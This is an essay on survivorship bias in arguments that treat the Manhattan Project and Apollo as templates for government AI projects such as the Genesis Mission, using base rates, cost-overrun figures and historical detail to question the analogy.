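# The Manhattan Project and Apollo as Models for AI: Survivorship Bias and the Record of State Megaprojects

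## What survivorship bias does to an argument from famous projects

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Apollo programme put the first people on the Moon in 1969. Each was very expensive, had one technical goal and reached it in under a decade. People who want a government to solve another hard problem have cited the two projects ever since, most recently for artificial intelligence. They usually argue that because the state built the bomb and reached the Moon, it can do the same for AI with enough money and urgency.

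In November 2025 President Trump launched the federal Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). Officials also compared its scale to Apollo's (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*). Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo as the template for a national project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The political scientist Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty rival analogies.

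People held up the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models for other fields before they did so for AI. Stine (2008), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, told Congress that people were citing both projects to show what concentrated research spending could do for energy. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, set up a Google alert and found somebody calling for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, on subjects such as cancer, fusion, nutritional supplements, and protecting the island of Manhattan from the sea. In American books, the phrase was rare during the Cold War and took off only after the Soviet Union fell.

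All these appeals lean on two cases that came out well, and nobody drew the two at random. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded and stayed visible. The standard illustration is the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied bullet holes in bombers returning from combat. Holes in a returning plane mark the places where a plane can take a hit and still get home; the planes that took hits elsewhere were not there to inspect. (The picture of a bomber covered in red dots that usually goes with the story is much younger than the story. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to a speaker at web conferences, Cameron Moll, who made it around 2005.)

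A trait that successful people share may be just as common among those who fail. The organisational researcher Jerker Denrell gives the example that all successful executives brush their teeth, as Krakovsky (2004) reports in a profile for Stanford's business school. At a seminar on people who had founded several companies, the speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support from sceptics. It struck Denrell that a person needs the same traits to fail spectacularly. Much the same is true of state projects. A huge budget, a fixed deadline, a forceful director and a president's backing helped build the bomb, but a state also needs them to spend several billion dollars on something that doesn't work.

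### Some terms

A megaproject is a large, complex venture that usually costs a billion dollars or more and takes many years. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) gives a similar definition, which covers airports and Olympic Games as well as particle accelerators. A crash programme is a narrower category, a state effort that accepts high cost and waste to reach a technical goal as fast as possible. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France, for example, is a megaproject but not a crash programme. Norris (2008) told a committee of the US National Academies that the Manhattan Project became an "all-out crash program" in September 1942, when Leslie Groves took charge. The first test explosion came a little over a thousand days later.

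Cost overrun means actual cost minus estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate, after removing general inflation. A project estimated at $10 billion that ends up costing $15 billion has an overrun of 50%. The baseline is the estimate used for the comparison, along with its date, and a late baseline can make a bad project's overrun look small. Benefit shortfall is the percentage by which actual benefits fall below those forecast at approval. A railway that was forecast to carry ten million passengers a year but carries six million has a shortfall of 40%.

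A reference class is the set of past projects whose results someone uses to forecast a new one. Anyone who reasons from the Manhattan Project and Apollo to AI is using a reference class of two projects, both of which succeeded.

### Forty crash programmes

Suppose governments have launched 40 crash programmes, the public has forgotten the failures, and everybody can name two successes. We could infer little from those two about the odds that a crash programme would succeed.

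Suppose, pessimistically, that each of the 40 programmes had a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 failed is then 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, and the chance that exactly one succeeded is 40 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁹, or about 0.066. The chance of at least two successes is therefore about 0.92. If each programme had a 50% chance, at least two successes would be almost certain.

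| Chance of success for each programme | Successes to expect among 40 | Probability of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 20 | more than 0.999 |

So a world where nine in ten crash programmes fail would produce two famous successes almost as reliably as a world where half succeed. Someone who starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely, and then learns that at least two programmes succeeded, should raise their probability of being in the world with the higher success rate from 50% to about 52%.

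The two successes are evidence against a very low success rate, such as 1%, and they refute the claim that governments can never succeed at such projects. But "the state can do the same for AI" can mean either that success is possible or that it is probable, and justifying the spending requires something like the second.

The result also depends heavily on the figure of 40 attempts. If there had been only five, the probability of at least two successes would be 0.08 at the low rate and 0.81 at the high one, and Manhattan and Apollo would be decent evidence that crash programmes work. The argument from famous projects therefore depends on how many times governments have tried, a number that people who make the argument hardly ever give.

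If every success became famous, hearing of only two among 40 programmes would be strong evidence of a low success rate, since a 50% rate should have produced about 20. This is why the example uses "at least two". Fame is a doubtful measure of how many programmes succeeded, however, for reasons given below. Real programmes also differ in difficulty and share causes of failure, so the table is not a historical estimate.

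### Why a warning label does not help much

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, used bets on start-up companies to test whether people discount examples they know were hand-picked. One group saw five "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, each with a founder who had graduated from college. Another group saw the same five companies, each with a co-founder who had dropped out. A control group saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded a unicorn. A winning bet earned a dollar.

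In an online experiment about start-ups, 87% of people who had seen examples of successful graduate founders bet on a graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of the control group. All 857 people who saw examples had confirmed beforehand that they understood the selection was biased. Most were still at least fairly confident in their bets, and many volunteered reasons, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are creative. Lifchits and colleagues concede that forcing a choice between two options may inflate the effect. But their examples were presented in a table without stories, and the effect may be stronger for the Manhattan Project, which comes with the story of Oppenheimer in the desert.

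They also warn against choosing the feature as well as the cases. In their toy population, four of the five successes in the story share a feature that only six of all 17 successes have. Across the whole population, that feature goes with failure more often than with success. The bomb and the Moon landing both had lavish state funding, but they also both had a feared rival and an end point that anyone could recognise. The advocate decides that the money was what mattered.

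A sample of successes can support a sound inference about a feature, such as being a crash programme, if the sample is representative and we know how common the feature is among all attempts, including failures. If crash programmes made up 30% of successful state technology efforts but only 10% of all such efforts, they would be three times as likely to succeed as the average effort. People who cite only two projects don't have either percentage.

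### Approval, records and memory

Projects vanish from view at several stages, and the stages distort the picture in different ways.

The first selection happens at approval. Governments reject or never fund most proposals, so there are no results for those ideas. If officials chose well, the approved projects would be better than the average proposal. Flyvbjerg argues that they are often worse, because the proposals that look best on paper tend to be those with the most flattering estimates.

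The surviving records can also favour successes. Companies with bad strategies close or change course, and information about what they tried becomes scarce, which Denrell calls the undersampling of failure. Cancelled state programmes probably leave fewer records than successful ones, and secret programmes may leave records that outsiders cannot read. Secrecy can also make a success look better than it was. Wellerstein points out that it hid the Manhattan Project's overruns from Congress while the work went on. Scholars then select from the surviving records. When the historian John Sawyer wrote in 1952 about early canals and railways whose builders had badly underestimated the cost, he admitted leaving out the failures and keeping the cases in which unexpectedly high demand had rescued the project. Flyvbjerg credits Sawyer with honesty but complains that later readers took the pattern for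 a general one.

Selection by memory is more severe than either, and it removes successes as well as failures. During the war the US Office of Scientific Research and Development ran dozens of programmes, including radar, mass production of penicillin, malaria drugs and the early work on fission that became the Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, judge the office a success on the whole, with a far-reaching influence on American technology after the war, and note that people who want a wartime model nearly always invoke the bomb instead. Counting only famous successes therefore undercounts successes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* likewise expects readers to think of only a "select few", and names Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project.

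Projects seem to get onto that short list when they end with a definite event on a known date, such as a bomb test or a landing. Wellerstein asks why so few people call for another War on Cancer, the long American research campaign. Doctors can now treat many cancers and researchers learned a lot, but this progress was slow and partial, and the campaign looks like a failure because cancer still kills a great many people.

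Critics of the Apollo model can make the same mistake. A critic who answers Apollo with the Sydney Opera House, which ran 1,400% over its budget, has also picked a case for its outcome, and notorious failures are as visible and as unrepresentative as famous successes. *The Apollo Fallacy and its Effect on U.S. Energy Policy* (Grossman, 2009) says that the United States tried several Apollo-like energy programmes, including synthetic fuels, fusion and a high-mileage car, and that all of them failed. These examples are informative, but they are prominent cases and not a count of everything the government attempted. The same article mentions large returns from modest federal research on refrigerators and window insulation. Both sides can avoid this bias by deciding which projects belong in the reference class before looking at how they turned out. Where successes are very rare, researchers can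 collect all of them and compare them with a random sample of the failures, provided they correct for having sampled successes at a higher rate.

The objection from survivorship bias is separate from the objection that the two projects are the wrong models to copy. Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) make the second objection about climate technology in *Technology policy and global warming*. An advocate could answer it by showing that the new task resembles building the bomb in every respect that matters, but would still not know how often projects like the bomb succeed.

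### Five meanings of success

Counting successes requires a definition of success. Flyvbjerg reports that megaproject research typically defines it as delivery on budget, on schedule and with the promised benefits. People who invoke the bomb and the Moon landing usually mean that the technology worked. A project can also work but drift from the purpose it was built for. Success can therefore be judged by five criteria: the technical goal, the budget, the schedule, the promised benefits and the original purpose.

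Projects often succeed on one measure and fail on another. The Manhattan Project met its technical goal, but it cost about $2 billion against an early guess of $400 million. Its original purpose was to deter a German bomb, but by the end the target was Japan, which had no bomb. The Channel Tunnel is a fine piece of engineering that passengers like using. However, its construction cost 80% more than estimated, its revenues were half the forecast, and a later economic evaluation concluded that Britain would have been better off without it. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year, €1 billion effort, was supposed to simulate an entire human brain on a computer. It ended in 2023 without meeting that goal, but whether it also failed on benefits is debatable, since the Federation of American Scientists credits it with significant advances in neuroscience.

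Grossman shows that whether a project counts as a success depends on the goal it is judged against. Apollo succeeded at landing people on the Moon and bringing them home. Had the goal been affordable lunar tourism, the same rockets and landings would count as a colossal waste of money. This problem arises early for an AI project because its backers tend to want several things from it. Chessen and Martell want AGI that is trustworthy, reflects American values, benefits Americans broadly and strengthens the economy and national security. A crash programme could build AGI on time without achieving any of these aims.

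The sections ahead therefore give a separate verdict on each of the five for the bomb programmes, energy schemes, laboratories and computing projects, as far as the evidence allows.

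## Calls for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme for AI

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI may want a budget on that scale, a secret laboratory, a single goal, one powerful director, or just urgency. The proposals of the past six years differ widely in which of these they include. The Genesis Mission, the one the US government has launched, includes few of them.

### When AGI is "a Manhattan Project away"

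Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked when a crash effort could bring AGI forward by years, and how outsiders would recognise that point. They argue that if the US government had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet broken the problem into pieces that engineers could work on. By 1942 physicists had done so. They call this later stage the "runway", when the key theory exists, many teams can work on the remaining sub-problems at once, and extra money speeds up progress.

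They set the scale by the peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, about 0.4% of GDP, or roughly $80 billion for the United States in 2020. They think a government could do without the remote laboratory, since it can spread computing work over many sites or quietly fund companies. Their version keeps the money and the urgency and treats the other features as optional. They don't advocate such a project, and they worry that a state which believes one could now succeed will rush and neglect safety.

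"Roadmap to a Roadmap" (2020) describes a "runway" stage, at which a Manhattan Project-style sprint could greatly shorten the time to artificial general intelligence. It judged that the field had probably not reached that stage, partly because no AI lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding. That has changed completely. The paper's test was that a lab that suddenly attracts far more money has probably found ways to use it, and by that test the field now looks much closer to the runway, if not on it. But the paper also assumed that a sprint would cost more than private companies could pay. The largest technology companies together now spend several times $80 billion a year on data centres and chips, which weakens the case for a state sprint in particular.

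### From a forecast to a slogan

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs' researchers to end up working in a secure facility, partly because he thought start-ups could not keep their secrets from China. His version therefore borrows the Manhattan Project's secrecy and central control as well as its urgency.

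In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) base a scenario they call the US National Project on this forecast and similar ideas from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In this scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses its lead to control AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher oppose the project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI.

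In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. It was the commission's top recommendation. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Pentagon would give AI a "DX" rating, its highest procurement priority, and the executive branch would get authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission borrowed the race and the single goal from the Manhattan Project, but it proposed ordinary defence procurement methods and no specific investment plan.

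In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recalls. He was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which dates from the original project. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a later post on X in which his department said that AI "is the next Manhattan Project". Both remarks borrow the project's name and the idea of a rival to beat, but neither sets out a plan.

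### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) established the Genesis Mission. In it, Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and credited the wartime project with laying a foundation for the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, which now run the mission. The mission aims to apply AI to scientific discovery, which is quite different from what the commission wanted, and the order does not call for building AGI.

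Trump told the energy secretary to combine federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and robotic laboratories into one platform, where researchers could train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. He gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, 90 days to identify computing resources, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one challenge. He attached no budget, and his order uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times.

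In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million in grants, and researchers sent in more than 5,000 submissions within six weeks. In July it chose 278 projects. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. The department could still withdraw from a selected project during negotiations. The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for using AI to deliver nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. By October, after a further round, the portfolio had reached 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Divided evenly among them, $293 million would be about $1 million each.

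Other commitments are larger. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing power and access to models. Even if they spent all of this in one year, it would be less than a tenth of the $80 billion that Levin and Maas had in mind.

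The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft from November would cap funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that lack of funding was limiting it. He has also had to rebut reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

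Genesis spends too little to count as a crash programme, and it has no single technical goal. Officials want to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, and they have spread the work over 33 challenges. No single test could show that they had succeeded, and scientists have no agreed unit for measuring scientific productivity. Gil calls the mission a "decade-long endeavor".

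The comparison is a bit better on waste. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch of the Genesis Mission, likens the grants to venture capital. Many teams get a nine-month first phase, and the director of Oak Ridge expects only about one in ten to reach the next. Some scientists fear that nine months is too short for basic research and will reward work that looks good quickly. Still, ending small grants early saves money, whereas the Manhattan Project built full-scale plants for several expensive methods of making bomb fuel before anybody knew which would work.

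The Department of Energy moved fast on hardware, switching on a new supercomputer, Lux, in less than a year. Otherwise, the headline figures in its *FACT SHEET* (2026) for the mission's first anniversary are mostly counts of inputs: projects, institutions, participating agencies and company pledges. This is normal after one year. But despite the comparison to a wartime project, Genesis looks like a large, coordinated research programme, so its eventual success or failure will be weak evidence about crash programmes.

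### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with his preferred "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force he announced on 4 October is therefore a task force on AI in general, and its name doesn't imply a project to build machines far cleverer than people.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) gives its tasks as coordinating the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI and consulting AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.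 Trump did not specify its powers, actions or oversight, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). As announced, it is a coordinating committee with no stated task of developing an AI system, so it resembles Los Alamos even less than Genesis does.

### International projects and projects for safety

Other people want several countries to do the work together, usually on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund and share. The phrase "CERN for AI" has several meanings. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used it for a plan to spend €20 billion on large computing centres in partnership with companies. Scientists who use it often mean a public laboratory doing open research. Unlike a crash programme, CERN's model involves no race and no fixed finishing date.

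In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published a far more drastic proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium. Only the consortium would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The plan keeps the Manhattan Project's central control and tight security but removes the rival, and so the main reason to hurry. It would also require more agreement between governments than the bomb or the Moon landing did.

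A third group would keep the crash programme but change its goal. The economist Samuel Hammond called in 2023 for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, and Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style national project is meant to produce AGI that people can trust. But safety has no clear moment of success. Everybody could see that Apollo 11 had reached the Moon, whereas engineers who believe they have made a powerful AI system safe could be wrong for years before anybody finds out.

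### Objections to the comparison

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 essay by Martin and Halina, sets out five differences, some of which have held up better than others. The first is that physicists had done the hard science before the project began, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. This argument is much weaker now, because AI systems have since improved enormously without anyone settling what intelligence is. The fourth, that no AI project had money on the Manhattan scale, no longer holds. Martin and Halina put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in today's money, and Amazon alone has pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure for US government customers.

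Their second objection still seems strong. The bomb was a tightly defined problem, and everyone at the first test knew it had worked, but researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI. The third was that war and emigration had gathered the best physicists in one country and put them under military discipline. AI experts work for competing companies, and many people who like the analogy would be appalled at conscripting them. The fifth was that fear of a Nazi bomb drove the Manhattan Project. Advocates today would answer that fear of China provides the same motivation.

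Martin and Halina accept one similarity, which is that people who build advanced AI for a government may have as little say over its use as the Manhattan Project's scientists had over the bomb's. The project succeeded in building the bomb, but the scientists who warned against using it on cities, and against the arms race that followed, had little influence on either.

Other critics look at who owns the technology. The economic historian Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), describes the bomb as a model of state-run industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of the search and advertising businesses, which paid for it first from their own cash and then increasingly through Wall Street. The business leaders in charge have enormous conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, others suspect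 them of protecting their market position.

Zhang (2025), in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, draws a similar contrast for the Genesis Mission. In the 1940s the government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, whereas now it is a "tenant" that hopes to use private companies' data and computers under an order that guarantees no money. The point about money was fair in December 2025 but is only partly so now, given the agencies' commitments.

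Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, argues that a success that depended on unique wartime conditions cannot simply be copied, and that AI advances through constant revision of data, algorithms and computing power, with no single breakthrough to aim at. Li also expected problems with electricity supply, cuts to federal research, and getting agencies, universities and companies to share what they have. Li directs an institute at a Chinese state think tank and is not a neutral judge of an American programme, but the refusal of the $1.2 billion suggests that Li's worry about steady funding was reasonable.

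Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful in one respect, which is that the head of an AI company can make a decision that might harm millions, much as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. But the harm from AI happens when other people misuse a model after its release, and no government ever released nuclear weapons to the public. She wants the US government to gain time to deal with these threats, which is close to the opposite of a race. A critic in Common Dreams objects particularly to secrecy, because wartime secrecy silenced atomic scientists who had doubts about the bomb.

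### The case for a national project

Most of these objections show that AI in 2026 is unlike the bomb in 1942. A defender can accept nearly all of them and still want a state project, because the argument for one can rest on a rival who might win, without the Manhattan Project as a precedent. In the strategic reasoning Levin and Maas describe, if one country can sprint to AGI then so can its rival, and each has a reason to start first even if neither would have wanted AGI on its own.

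Even opponents of a national project acknowledge that there is a safety argument for one. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that criminals or terrorists misuse AI as low under a US National Project and high if companies carry on much as they do now. Their reason is that a central project could impose safeguards and keep dangerous models from spreading. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and the risk of war as higher under the national project. These ratings are their own judgements, but they make the choice look less one-sided than either camp tends to admit.

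They also list seven things that a national project would have to get right, including building the technology, keeping its lead, avoiding war, making AI that does what people intend, and preventing a seizure of power at home. If the project had a 90% chance of success on each, independently, its chance of managing all seven would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

*China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) argues that the project's real lessons were talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them. That may be good advice, but it can be followed through ordinary science policy, without a crash programme.

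### Who asks how often such projects succeed

Martin and Halina observe that people who invoke the Manhattan Project or Apollo want to borrow its "implications of success". But Martin and Halina go on to compare AI with the bomb, and don't ask how other crash programmes turned out.

Levin and Maas come closer to addressing survivorship bias, but they first commit it themselves. To argue that AGI will probably become achievable through large-scale engineering at some point, they cite five successful projects as what they call the most comparable precedents: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory and CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They include ITER, the fusion reactor still under construction, in their cost comparison but not in this list.

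In a footnote, Levin and Maas cite the failure of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 after misjudging how ready the field was. They accept that governments may repeat the mistake, but write that even if states attempt ten sprints and nine are premature, the possibility of the tenth is worth taking seriously.

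This is a good reason to prepare for such a project, but someone deciding whether to fund one also needs to know how often such projects succeed. At $80 billion a year for three and a half years, about as long as the Manhattan Project took, each attempt would cost $280 billion. If one in ten worked, governments would spend $2.8 trillion for each success; if one in two did, they would spend $560 billion. AGI might be worth either sum, but both success rates are hypothetical. To estimate the real rate, a government would have to count all the attempts, including those that failed.

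## What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost, achieved and depended on

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both reached their technical goals. Their records on budget, schedule, benefits and purpose are more mixed, and some of those judgements depend on which document one uses as the baseline.

### Budget

In June 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, sent President Roosevelt an $85 million plan for work on the bomb. Reed describes the plan as covering a mixture of pilot and larger plants, so it was hardly an estimate for a finished weapon. Stine cites an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By December 1942 the estimate had reached $400 million, and Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, admitted that nobody could yet calculate the amount "even approximately". The project ultimately cost $2 billion,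 or $30–50 billion in today's money.

In 1961, NASA's cost estimators first put the whole Apollo programme at about $7 billion. Managers raised this to $10–12 billion before showing it to James Webb, the head of the agency. Within hours Webb changed it to $20 billion and sent it to Vice President Lyndon Johnson. He called the increase an "administrator's discount". This version comes from a NASA symposium paper quoted in The Strategist. Piers Bizony's biography of Webb, quoted in *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, has the figure rising from $10 billion to $13 billion and then past $20 billion, after Webb complained that his staff had assumed everything would work every time. In both versions, the politicians were given at least twice the estimators' original figure.

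Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Adding the robotic Moon probes and the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practised for Apollo, brings the total to $28 billion, or $338 billion in 2025 dollars. Spending the same share of US GDP in 2019 would have taken about $641 billion, according to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*.

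| Baseline | Estimate | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb: plan of June 1942 | $85 million | $2 billion | 2,250% |
| Bomb: early estimate cited by Stine | $148 million | $2 billion | 1,250% |
| Bomb: Bush's figure of December 1942 | $400 million | $2 billion | 400% |
| Apollo: NASA's estimators | $7 billion | $25.8 billion | 270% |
| Apollo: after the managers' increase | $10–12 billion | $25.8 billion | 115–160% |
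| Apollo: Webb's figure | $20 billion | $25.8 billion | 29% |

These percentages don't adjust for inflation. If Webb was thinking in 1961 prices, Apollo's real overrun on his figure was probably nearer 15 or 20%. There is no overrun if the programme is defined more narrowly. Stine uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion, which appears to leave out most of the facilities and overhead. Apollo's reputation for keeping roughly to its budget therefore owes a lot to Webb's padding. The padding was also risky. When Webb told Kennedy in April 1961 that a landing would cost more than $20 billion, Kennedy put off the decision even though Yuri Gagarin had flown in space two days earlier, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*.

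The bomb could run to five times its budget partly because its cost was hidden within much larger war spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts that cost at $20 billion to August 1945, in 1996 prices, or 0.6% of the roughly $3.3 trillion spent on the whole American war effort. The B-29 bomber cost more. Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, puts the Army's spending on the bomb in 1944 at an average of $2.5 million a day, or about $900 million for the year. This is in line with the peak of 0.4% of GDP that Levin and Maas use as their benchmark.

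The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and, because turnover was high, some 500,000 Americans in total. Few of them were scientists. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that the project spent about 80% of its money on the plants that made bomb fuel and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. Industry also did most of the work on Apollo. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while its contractors' workforce rose from 36,500 to 376,700 in five years, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

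### Schedule

Bush forecast dates better than costs. In December 1942 he saw an "extremely small" chance that the project would be producing one bomb per month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance in the first half of 1945. He and his deputy expected to have six bombs by then. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, about two weeks after that period ended, and the project had three bombs by the end of the summer. This was very close for a forecast made two and a half years ahead about an industry that did not yet exist. The project was late, however, by the June 1942 forecast that weapons would be ready in 1944.

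The Manhattan Project kept to the later schedule by paying for several routes at once. In June 1942 Bush's group had four methods of making bomb fuel under way and hoped to cut them to one or two within six months. By December they had dropped only one, and Bush thought it unsafe to drop another. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, spent about half of the project's money on two full-size uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The plants were at first competing options, but neither did the whole job well enough, so the managers ran them in sequence, along with a third, smaller plant. They also spent $27 million on plants for a back-up material that they hardly used during the war.

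In the summer of 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from the new reactors would not work in the bomb design they had planned. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design. The uranium bomb still looked feasible, so the whole project did not depend on the new plutonium design working.

When Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight, according to NASA. In a letter to Kennedy in late 1962, NASA administrator James Webb said the agency could keep to its own, earlier target of late 1967 with $9.9 billion over two years. For $11.6 billion, he was prepared to try for late 1966 on an "all-out crash basis", though he warned that this date was not based on detailed plans.

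Kennedy did not take the faster option. He had given Apollo the highest national priority that April, but when the head of human spaceflight wanted an extra $400 million in November, Webb refused to ask Congress for the money or take it from NASA's science programmes. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, Webb told the president that he would not run a programme that put everything else second to the landing. Apollo is therefore a slightly awkward example of a crash programme, because the man running it had offered to go faster and was content not to.

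In January 1967 a fire in an Apollo capsule killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and did not fly a crew in it until October 1968. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline but more than a year and a half after NASA's own target. If Kennedy had promised a landing by the end of 1967, people would remember Apollo as a late success.

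### Benefits and purpose

By late 1944 the Manhattan Project's leaders were more or less convinced that Germany, whose bomb they had set out to deter, posed no atomic threat. (The German army had decided against a large bomb programme in 1942.) Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* that the aim then shifted "almost imperceptibly" to using the bomb on Japan. The people at the top never seriously considered whether to stop. Wellerstein thinks the scale of the investment made the question impossible to raise.

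How we judge the project's benefits depends on how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender. Bush had argued that one powerful bomb, with more to follow, "might readily end the war" if the enemy was already wavering. Japan surrendered days after the second bomb, but historians still disagree about how large a part the bombs played. The $2 billion leaves out costs that came later. The managers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, dealt with radioactive waste by temporary methods, and their successors did the same for decades. Hanford became the most contaminated site in the country, and the cleanup is still going on. The project's secrecy also failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most after the war, because Soviet spies had penetrated the project deeply.

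Stine lists four aims NASA had for Apollo besides the landing: establishing technology for other national interests in space, achieving American preeminence there, exploring the Moon scientifically, and developing the ability to work on it. The programme achieved preeminence, and the astronauts did a good deal of science. Astronauts were able to work on the Moon from 1969 to 1972, for up to three days at a time. NASA cancelled the last three planned missions, Apollo 18 to 20, in 1970, and stated in its 1973 budget proposal that the programme had accomplished its objectives and needed no more money. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) still describes Apollo as the only successful programme for landing people on the Moon.

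Unlike the bomb project, Apollo kept its original purpose of beating the Soviet Union. This made it easy to end, because there was little reason to keep paying once the Americans had won. Wellerstein points out that many people at the time saw Apollo as extravagant propaganda in a country with more pressing problems. Whether its benefits to the wider economy repaid its cost is a separate question.

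### Wellerstein's objection

Wellerstein thinks the Manhattan Project is a poor model because it was a long shot. He argues that with a few more months of delay, it could easily have produced nothing before the invasion of Japan or the end of the war. The first test came 34 months after Groves took over, so a 10% delay would have moved it to the end of October 1945, and the Americans planned to invade in November. The bomb would still have worked, but the project would have been remembered as a vast diversion of steel and labour from the war effort.

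Wellerstein also stresses how unlikely the decision to build the bomb was. American science administrators were sceptical until British scientists persuaded them in 1941, partly with a calculation that underestimated the fuel needed for a bomb. The Germans, who decided not to build one, had a more accurate figure. Bush then went straight to Roosevelt, who approved the project, apparently without consulting any outside body. Wellerstein thinks the government might well have delayed the project or never started it if more people had been involved.

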